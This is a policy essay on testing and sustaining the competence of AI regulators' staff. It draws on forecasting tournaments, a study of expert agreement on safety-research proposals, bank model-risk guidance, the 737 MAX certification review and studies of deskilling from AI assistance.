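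In 2022 the US-based Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament on long-term risks. It brought together specialists in fields such as AI and nuclear weapons with "superforecasters", people who had excellent records in earlier tournaments but usually no special knowledge of these subjects. By mid-2025, several dozen of the short-term questions had answers, and the two groups had been about equally accurate on them overall.

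Both groups expected AI to progress much more slowly than it did. The superforecasters put the chance of an AI reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 2.3%, and the specialists put it at 8.6%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. The forecasts' Brier scores are 0.95 and 0.84, both worse than the 0.25 that a forecast of 50% would have scored. Across four questions on AI benchmarks, the specialists gave the actual results an average probability of about 25%, and the superforecasters about 10%.

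So the specialists' credentials were only a modest sign of accuracy on AI. The four questions also provide less evidence than four independent questions would, because anyone who underestimates the general pace of AI will get all four wrong. The institute found no clear link between people's accuracy on short-term questions and their views on whether AI might cause human extinction, so we can't use the scores to decide which side of that argument to believe.

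The institute now runs a monthly panel, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, with more than 300 AI scientists, industry staff, economists and policy researchers. It will give a much longer record, but many of its questions won't have answers until 2030 or later.

An authority can get answers sooner by asking its officials to forecast test results. They might estimate the chance that a team of hackers gets past a model's safeguards within two weeks, or that a second laboratory confirms a developer's figure. Each result would also give officials the prompt feedback that safety cases lack, so the exercise might improve their judgement as well as measure it.

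### When experts set the answer key

Some judgements can never be checked against an outcome, so testers may have to mark people by whether experts agree with them. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) did this in *TASTE* to find out how well AI models judge proposals for AI safety research. They recruited ten safety researchers with between six months and four years of experience to score 135 proposals written by an AI model. Four of them scored each proposal independently from 1 to 5, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

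Before the discussions, two researchers comparing the same two proposals on a question preferred the same one 53% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. Discussion alone didn't help, since researchers agreed with those from the other pair 49% of the time afterwards. Agreement rose to 68% only for preferences that the researcher held with "strong" confidence, which were fewer than a fifth of the total, and to 83% if the researcher's scores for the two proposals also differed by at least two points. Only about 20 of some 350 comparisons met both conditions.

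Baig and colleagues also compared proposals on different questions to get more material, for a total of 92 pairs of proposals. The "right" answer for each pair is one researcher's confident preference. To estimate how well humans do on the test, they compared these preferences with scores from the two researchers in the other discussion pair. The scores matched the preferences 77% of the time. The best AI model, Claude Fable 5, matched 60% of the time, with a margin of error of roughly ten points either way. The other models were close to chance.

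A model that scores low on this test may still be able to tell the proposals apart. The researchers and the models had the same instructions not to focus on how well a proposal answered its question, but the models often did so anyway. Baig and colleagues report that Fable 5 got 69% on the 74 pairs from different questions, which implies about 23% on the 18 pairs from the same question. That is a small sample, but the result looks more like a different preference than guessing. The models were also inconsistent in the way that the CWS ratio penalises. Swapping the order of two proposals changed their stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points, and the models whose probabilities changed more tended to do worse.

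Readers of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong raised two good objections. First, the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal and the models couldn't search the web, so neither may have given a considered opinion. Second, only the researchers had talked to each other. One of the paper's authors agreed that it would be fairer to say that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have discussed the proposals.

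### How disagreement limits a score

If the experts who set the key are sometimes wrong, an official who is always right will lose marks. A simple model gives an idea of how many. Suppose each pair of proposals has one right answer, and two experts each find it with probability p, independently of each other. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

Solving this for p gives the experts' accuracy. This is also a perfect judge's expected score, because a perfect judge agrees with the key exactly when the key is right.

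| Agreement between experts | Score of a perfect judge |
|---|---|
| 53% | 62% |
| 68% | 80% |
| 77% | 87% |
| 83% | 91% |

If the answer key is the researchers' first, unfiltered preferences, a flawless official would therefore score about 62%, and a pass mark of 70% would fail nearly everyone who deserved to pass. Comparing officials with the experts' own level of agreement is more sensible than expecting 100%. *Beyond Better Ideas* (2026) judges AI reviewers of 70 research proposals this way, using how well individual human reviewers agree with the whole panel as the benchmark.

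The model is optimistic if the experts share blind spots, as two reviewers of the same audits may. They will then agree with each other and mark down a better-informed official. The researchers in *TASTE* may share blind spots too, because they came from one fellowship programme and one research centre. Their confidence doesn't rule this out, since Kahneman and Klein found that people can be very confident on thin evidence if it is consistent.

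Removing disputed items raises the ceiling on scores but changes what the test measures. An authority that kept only the safety cases on which its experts confidently agreed would be left with the obvious ones, while officials probably need the most skill for the rest.

Some of the disagreement is avoidable. Baig and colleagues used a language model to sort the causes of disagreement in the recorded discussions. In 17% of cases one researcher had misread the proposal, in 9% one didn't know about relevant earlier work, and in 6% both found the text confusing. More time and a better draft could fix much of that. But 23% came from different expectations about the facts, such as how widely a technique would work, and these disagreements may disappear when someone runs the experiment. Another 21% came from different views of how much importance, feasibility and novelty should count. These may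 never be resolved, and marking officials on them would partly measure whether they share the examiners' priorities.

### Choosing who or what sets the key

According to Baig and colleagues, researchers have tried several replacements for expert opinion, including citation counts, whether and where a paper was published, and the results of later experiments. Experimental results are probably the fairest of these, but they take time and money, and they exist only for ideas that someone has tested.

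*TastyBench*, another test of AI models, ranks papers by how quickly they gain citations. This needs no experts, but it favours methods that many other researchers can use, and a correct warning about an unpopular subject might gain hardly any citations. *IdeaTaste* (2026) had six models write more than 90,000 research proposals based on the literature available in 2025, and scored them by how closely they matched what the same fields published in 2026. This rewards predicting what a field will publish, even if the field is heading in the wrong direction. Experts who reviewed proposals without knowing their source gave the lowest ratings to AI ideas that no human paper shared. This offers the scoring method some support, but those experts may have the same tastes as the people who wrote the papers.

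For a test on safety cases, an authority will probably have to rely on people for at least part of the answer key. Developers know the most about their own systems, but they also benefit most from a lenient key. If the authority's senior officials set it, newcomers will score well by thinking like their bosses. A mixed panel from several organisations seems better, with members chosen partly for their results on seed questions and forecasts. It should probably exclude anyone who rates the same case differently when it is repeated. If five experts are each right 62% of the time and their errors are unrelated, a majority vote is right about 72% of the time. The gain shrinks if their errors are related, for example because they all learned from the same people, so members should write down their judgements separately before they meet.

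The test can still include the disputed safety cases if the marking changes. Examiners could ask the official to set out the best argument on each side and name the assumption the disagreement depends on, instead of asking whether the case is sound. Experts from each side would then mark whether the official had described that side's position correctly, which they can do without agreeing on who is right.

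## When staff skill becomes institutional capacity and how long it lasts

An authority with good reviewers can still produce poor reviews, because the results also depend on how its staff combine their work, who listens to them, and whether they still have the skills they showed when they were last tested.

### Why individual scores don't add up

A flawed bias audit might lead to a correction only if an official notices the fault, judges correctly that it is serious, convinces the legal department, and gets the employer to fix the tool. If each step succeeds 80% of the time, regardless of how the others went, the whole chain succeeds

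0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.41

or 41% of the time. Training officials until they noticed every fault would raise this only to 51%. The weakest step usually matters most. If the legal department accepts 40% of findings and the other three steps succeed 90% of the time, the chain works 29% of the time. Perfect noticing would raise that to 32%, while getting the legal department to 80% would double it to 58%.

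The 41% may be too low, because an obvious fault is probably easier to handle at every step. If all four steps succeeded on the same 80% of faults, the chain would succeed 80% of the time.

Reviewers who check the same file can catch faults that others miss. If two reviewers each catch 60% of faults independently, both miss 0.4 × 0.4 = 16%, so together they catch 84%. But if neither can see a fifth of the faults, because nobody taught them to ask how recruiters use a ranking, each must catch 75% of the rest to reach 60% overall. Together they then catch 94% of the rest, which is only 75% of all faults.

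Adding a third reviewer with the same training and score as the first two would raise the share of faults caught to 79%. Adding a weaker reviewer instead, who catches only 40% of faults but is equally good at finding every kind, would raise it to 85%. An authority that always hires the highest scorer would therefore catch fewer faults in this case.

A second reviewer also raises more false alarms. If each reviewer wrongly flags 10% of sound audits and a flag from either one counts, the pair wrongly flags 19%. In 1,000 audits, 50 of them flawed, adding the second reviewer catches 12 more flawed audits and wrongly flags about 86 more sound ones. These calculations also assume that neither reviewer is less careful because someone else is checking.

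### A table of who can do what

A coverage table lists the tasks an institution has to do and the people who have passed a test for each. For a small unit of five officials, it might look like this:

| Task | Officials who have passed | Left if A leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun a statistical analysis | A | 0 |
| Find out how a tool is used in practice | A, B, D | 2 |
| Apply discrimination law to the results | C, D | 2 |
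| Check an AI agent's permissions and logs | A | 0 |
| Judge an outside expert's report | A, B | 1 |
| Draft an enforcement order | C, E | 2 |

Two of the six tasks depend entirely on A, but neither the average of 2.2 tests passed per official nor a published head count of five experts would show this. If each official has a 15% chance of leaving in a given year, the unit has a 15% chance of losing the only person who can do a particular task. If two people can do it, the chance of losing both is about 2%, provided they don't leave together for the same employer. Training B to rerun an analysis would therefore do more for the unit than making A better at it.

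Some rows should cover work that needs more than one profession. Just Security's *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting* argues that AI engineers and lawyers use different vocabularies and that people fluent in both are rare. A unit with an excellent statistician and an excellent lawyer can still fail if neither can explain to the other why a ratio of 0.67 based on 20 applicants is weak evidence.

The table doesn't show how many days each task needs. An authority should record this too, because A can't do four people's work in the same week. The results also depend on how well each test measures the skill.

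### Getting a finding acted on

Banks use statistical models to decide who gets a loan and how much capital to hold. The US Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), known as SR 11-7, asked banks to ensure that these models face "effective challenge", meaning criticism that leads to changes. According to the guidance, effective challenge requires competence, influence and incentives, and the incentives are stronger when the challengers are independent of the developers.

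The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks and issued SR 11-7 jointly with the Federal Reserve, later wrote a handbook for its examiners. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* pointed them to evidence of each:

| Requirement | Evidence for examiners | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | Training, technical knowledge suited to the bank's models, staff turnover | Whether these people would find a fault in a particular model |
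| Independence | Reporting lines, pay, separation of developers from validators | Whether a validator softens findings to stay on good terms with colleagues |
| Influence | Authority to restrict a model, support from senior managers, access to the board, minutes of its meetings | Whether anyone has used that authority |

The handbook also covered small banks, where one manager may run both development and validation. It suggested that a committee settle disputes between the two groups and that this manager not vote.

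Most of this evidence describes arrangements. An examiner could learn more by tracking what happens to validators' objections. If validators raised 40 serious objections last year, the examiner could ask how many led to a change, how many managers overruled, and how long each took to resolve. A 100% success rate isn't necessarily good, since it could mean validators raise only objections they expect to win.

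In April 2026 the agencies replaced SR 11-7 with the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which keeps effective challenge and much the same three requirements for it. The new guidance is less demanding in other respects. SR 11-7 called for banks to review each model at least once a year, but the new guidance lets the frequency vary. Supervisors won't criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance, though they can still act against violations of law and unsafe practices. The guidance also excludes generative AI and AI agents, on the grounds that they are new and changing fast.

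The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that announced the change, also withdrew the examiners' handbook. It said the agencies planned to ask for information about banks' use of AI, including AI agents. An AI authority can still use the definition and the handbook's list of evidence, but it can't cite a current American inspection regime that applies them to the newest systems.

### What the regulator of the 737 MAX could see

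The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the Boeing 737 MAX in 2017. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019. Both accidents appear to have involved the interaction between MCAS, software that could push the nose down, and the sensors that measure the angle of the wings to the airflow. The FAA then invited a team from its own staff, NASA and nine foreign authorities to examine the certification. The team's report, the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), shows how an institution can miss a danger for reasons that no test of its engineers would reveal.

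American law allows the FAA to authorise a manufacturer's employees to approve parts of a design on its behalf. The FAA initially let Boeing's unit accept about 40% of the project's certification plans, and later more. It kept the safety documents related to MCAS at first, then delegated those too. The reviewers objected that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess Boeing's work on it independently. They didn't object to delegation in general, which most aviation authorities use to gain access to expertise.

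This was partly because FAA staff lacked access to complete information about MCAS. Boeing had revised many documents from the previous 737 instead of writing new ones, so the description of MCAS was scattered among them, and different groups at the FAA learned about different parts. During flight tests, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds but didn't update the safety assessment. The description of MCAS was removed from the draft manual for pilots, so the FAA board responsible for training needs wasn't fully aware of the system.

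Staffing made it harder for the FAA to connect the information it had. Its office overseeing Boeing had 45 people, against about 1,500 in Boeing's delegated unit. Only 24 of the 45 were engineers, six of them senior. Each Boeing aircraft programme had two of the office's technical staff, some of them new to the work. Overseers need fewer people than the organisation they oversee, so the ratio of 33 to 1 doesn't prove a shortage, and the Joint Authorities Technical Review said only that 24 engineers "may not be sufficient". Having two people per programme is more worrying, because one resignation would remove half of a programme's technical oversight staff.

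Boeing's designated engineers could have filled some of the gap, but the team found signs of undue pressure on them. Under company procedures, they were supposed to try to solve problems internally before involving the FAA's experts. If they contacted the FAA about a technical question, they had to submit a summary of the conversation to their own unit.

One weakness was in the official guidance. Boeing assumed that pilots would respond correctly within four seconds of a malfunction, in line with figures the FAA had published for test pilots. In that time MCAS would move the tail surface by about 1.1 degrees, which pilots should be able to handle. The review team found no studies supporting the FAA's figures, and research on airline pilots had found much slower reactions. An engineer who knew the guidance perfectly would have accepted the four-second assumption, and that answer would have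 been correct on an exam based on the guidance.

The team believed that more FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design, but they made this judgement in hindsight, after meeting for four weeks in total and working from preliminary accident reports. An AI authority could test the same idea directly by planting one flaw in two versions of a developer's file, one that describes the system clearly and one that spreads the same facts over ten documents. If officials found the flaw 80% of the time in the first version and 20% in the second, the authority should demand better files before paying for more training.

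### Whether skill fades when AI does the work

A test result can also go out of date because the person has changed. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for growths that could become cancer. Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced an AI that marks suspicious spots on the screen. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, reports that they counted only procedures done without the AI. The share in which doctors found at least one such growth fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648). The margin of error for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

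Nobody assigned patients or doctors at random, so different patients, the season or some other change at the clinics could explain part of the drop. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, urged similar caution in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025). The researchers told The Hospitalist they believed the change was real because it appeared in several centres and among most of the 19 doctors, each of whom had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They also found a larger fall in centres that had started with higher rates. Good performers might have lost the most, but chance would also produce this pattern, since a centre whose rate was high by chance in the first three months will tend to have a lower rate in the next three.

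A later Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 procedures before, during and after they used a similar AI:

| Procedures with at least one growth of 5 mm or more | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
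| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced doctors found more while they had the AI. After it was removed, neither group differed reliably from where it had started, once the researchers adjusted for differences between the doctors. The results don't rule out a modest loss, such as a fall from 28% to about 23% for the experienced doctors. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer procedures in the last phase, and most of the 13 had used the AI for only about 100 procedures, so the trial provides little evidence about the effects of years of daily use.

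By contrast, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that trainees who learned with AI did better in later colonoscopies, but the study followed only six doctors.

People may also never acquire a skill. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomised trial at Anthropic in which 52 mostly junior software engineers learned to use an unfamiliar programming library. Those with an AI assistant scored 50% on a quiz afterwards, and those without scored 67%. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code, the part of the quiz closest to oversight. The group with the assistant finished about two minutes faster on average, a difference that could be due to chance. Participants who asked the AI to explain things tended to score better than those who had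 it write the code, but they chose how to use it, so their way of using it may not explain the difference. The trial measured one short session, so it shows slower learning rather than the decay of an established skill.

The evidence doesn't settle whether an experienced official's unaided skill would fade, or how fast, but it does justify measuring it. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, an opinion piece, recommends regular practice without AI, as pilots practise flying without the autopilot, but gives no evidence on how much practice is enough. An authority could have officials do one review in ten without their AI assistant and plant faults in some of those files. This would give officials practice and let the authority measure their skill. Because the authority would know which faults it had planted, it would avoid the main problem in the colonoscopy studies, which is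 that nobody knows how many growths the patients had.

### How often to test again

In November 2026, METR estimated that AI time horizons double about every 3.6 months (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*). A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. EU member states report on their authorities' resources every two years, and at that rate of doubling, the time horizons of the agents that officials supervise could grow about a hundredfold between reports.

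Some of an official's skills become obsolete faster than others. The ability to notice that METR's tasks are mostly software, or that a ratio based on 20 applicants is unreliable, will still be useful in 2028. Knowledge of how AI agents fail, or of which mistakes an assistant makes, could be out of date within months. A single expiry date for all tests would therefore be too late for some skills and needlessly early for others.

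| What goes out of date | Usual cause | When to check |
|---|---|---|
| The coverage table | Someone leaves, moves or takes long leave | The same week |
| Skill at supervising agents or using an assistant | A new model or new tools | Before officials rely on them |
| Skill at reviewing without AI | Lack of practice | A few planted cases every quarter |
| Knowledge of law and statistics | New rules, forgetting | Every year or two |

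The test items also need checking, because a new model may be able to answer them unaided. These intervals are a reasonable starting point, but no study of AI supervisors shows how fast their scores change.

Staff turnover can quickly make an authority's average test score outdated. If a fifth of the staff leave each year, only 64% of the people tested in 2024 would still be there in 2026, and about half in 2027.

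Frequent tests have to be small, which makes their results noisy. If a unit catches 24 of 30 planted faults in one quarter, its true hit rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 65% to 95%. Pooling four quarters narrows the margin to roughly seven points either way. An authority needs about 290 faults in each period it compares to have a good chance of detecting a fall from 80% to 70%. It should therefore watch the trend over a year or more and not reorganise a unit because of one bad quarter.

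### Who should do the testing, and what to publish

An authority can test its own staff cheaply and often, with cases that resemble its real work. But it also has an interest in good results, and screeners at American airports did better on covert tests run by the airports than on those run by headquarters. *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting* describes a related problem in AI regulation. When the law sets a vague requirement, such as adequate human oversight, and no published standard defines it, the provider's own paperwork tends to become the standard. An authority that designs, takes and grades its own tests likewise sets the standard by which it is judged.

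Peers from another authority know the job and have less to gain from a flattering result, though they may be lenient if they expect to be reviewed in return. The 737 MAX review was largely a peer review, and the FAA members on the team had taken no part in the certification. The team reported that it had no maintenance experts and so declined to judge whether the aircraft's design suited maintenance crews. Outside auditors have no colleagues to protect, but they may know less about the work, and they depend on a client who can hire someone else.

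The authority could run the quarterly tests, a peer could write and mark some of the hidden cases, and an auditor could check once a year that the published figures match the records. Banks divide the work similarly. According to the Federal Reserve's 2026 guidance, internal auditors generally assess whether model validation is rigorous rather than repeat it.

The public needs enough information to interpret a score. An authority could publish:

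- hit rates and false-alarm rates for each type of fault, with the number of cases and the margin of error
- the date, who wrote and marked the test, and whether staff could use AI
- how many current staff have taken it
- how many tasks have no tested official, or only one
- each outside recommendation and what the authority did about it

The last item has a precedent in Peru, where von Knebel notes that two regulators publish the comments they receive on draft rules and their reasons for accepting or rejecting them. The authority should keep individual scores and unused test files private. Hidden cases matter more once the results are public, because publishing scores encourages coaching. The authority might also wait a few months before naming a specific gap, because a firm could time a weak submission to exploit it.

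Testing also takes working time. If 30 officials each do two 100-minute tasks, the unit loses 100 hours, a modest amount of time for an estimate of its average score. Reliable individual scores would require sixteen 90-minute tasks each, or 720 hours in total. It seems sensible to reserve the longer tests for decisions about individuals, such as who may approve a high-risk system alone.

The loss of trust is harder to estimate. Officials who think that one missed fault could end their career have a reason to flag everything, or to keep quiet about real mistakes. The 737 MAX team recommended that Boeing's designated engineers be able to speak to the FAA without fear of reprisal. An authority can lower the risk by reporting results only for the unit as a whole and showing officials their own results privately. Managers who approve reviews should take the same tests.

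### Borrowed and bought expertise

Small authorities can't employ a specialist for every kind of system. If five of them each need an expert on AI agents for 40 days a year, together they need 200 days, a little less than one full-time job. Sharing one specialist would be far cheaper than hiring five, and that person would see five times as many cases as someone working for a single authority. Outsiders can also bring knowledge that no authority has yet, and an outside statistician may notice something a team of lawyers has overlooked for years.

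Five countries that shared a specialist would also share blind spots, and the specialist's resignation would leave a gap in all five at once. The contract price also excludes the staff time needed to brief the expert and check the result.

People who know frontier AI well have often worked for the companies being supervised, or hope to. Von Knebel reviews mixed evidence on moves between government and industry. Some studies find that industry prefers to hire regulators who were tougher than average, which gives officials a reason to become competent. Others find that commissioners who later join industry become friendlier to it in their final year in office. Advisory panels are quick and cheap to set up, but their membership can tilt the advice. For example, four of the 52 members of the EU's expert group on AI ethics were ethicists.

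Regulatory sandboxes let officials learn by working alongside a developer. Ahern (2025), in *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act*, points out that sandboxes take a lot of staff time and help only the few firms admitted, and that there is little research on whether they work. Most experience with them comes from financial technology. An authority that expects its staff to learn from a sandbox could test how well they find planted errors before and after taking part, and compare their results with those of colleagues who didn't.

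The strongest reason not to rely on outsiders is that someone on staff still has to know when to call them and whether to believe them. New York's enforcement department could have consulted a technology office but didn't. Von Knebel adds that borrowed expertise can deepen dependence if the knowledge leaves with the expert. A contract could require the expert to work beside an official who then takes the relevant test, so that the official can be added to the coverage table.

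An authority can measure how much it depends on outside experts by planting serious errors in their reports, such as an analysis of a hiring tool, and seeing whether the officials who commissioned the reports notice. If the officials catch 70% of the errors, outside expertise extends what the authority can do. If they catch only 10%, the contractors are in effect making the decisions, and the authority's first hire should be someone who can check their work.
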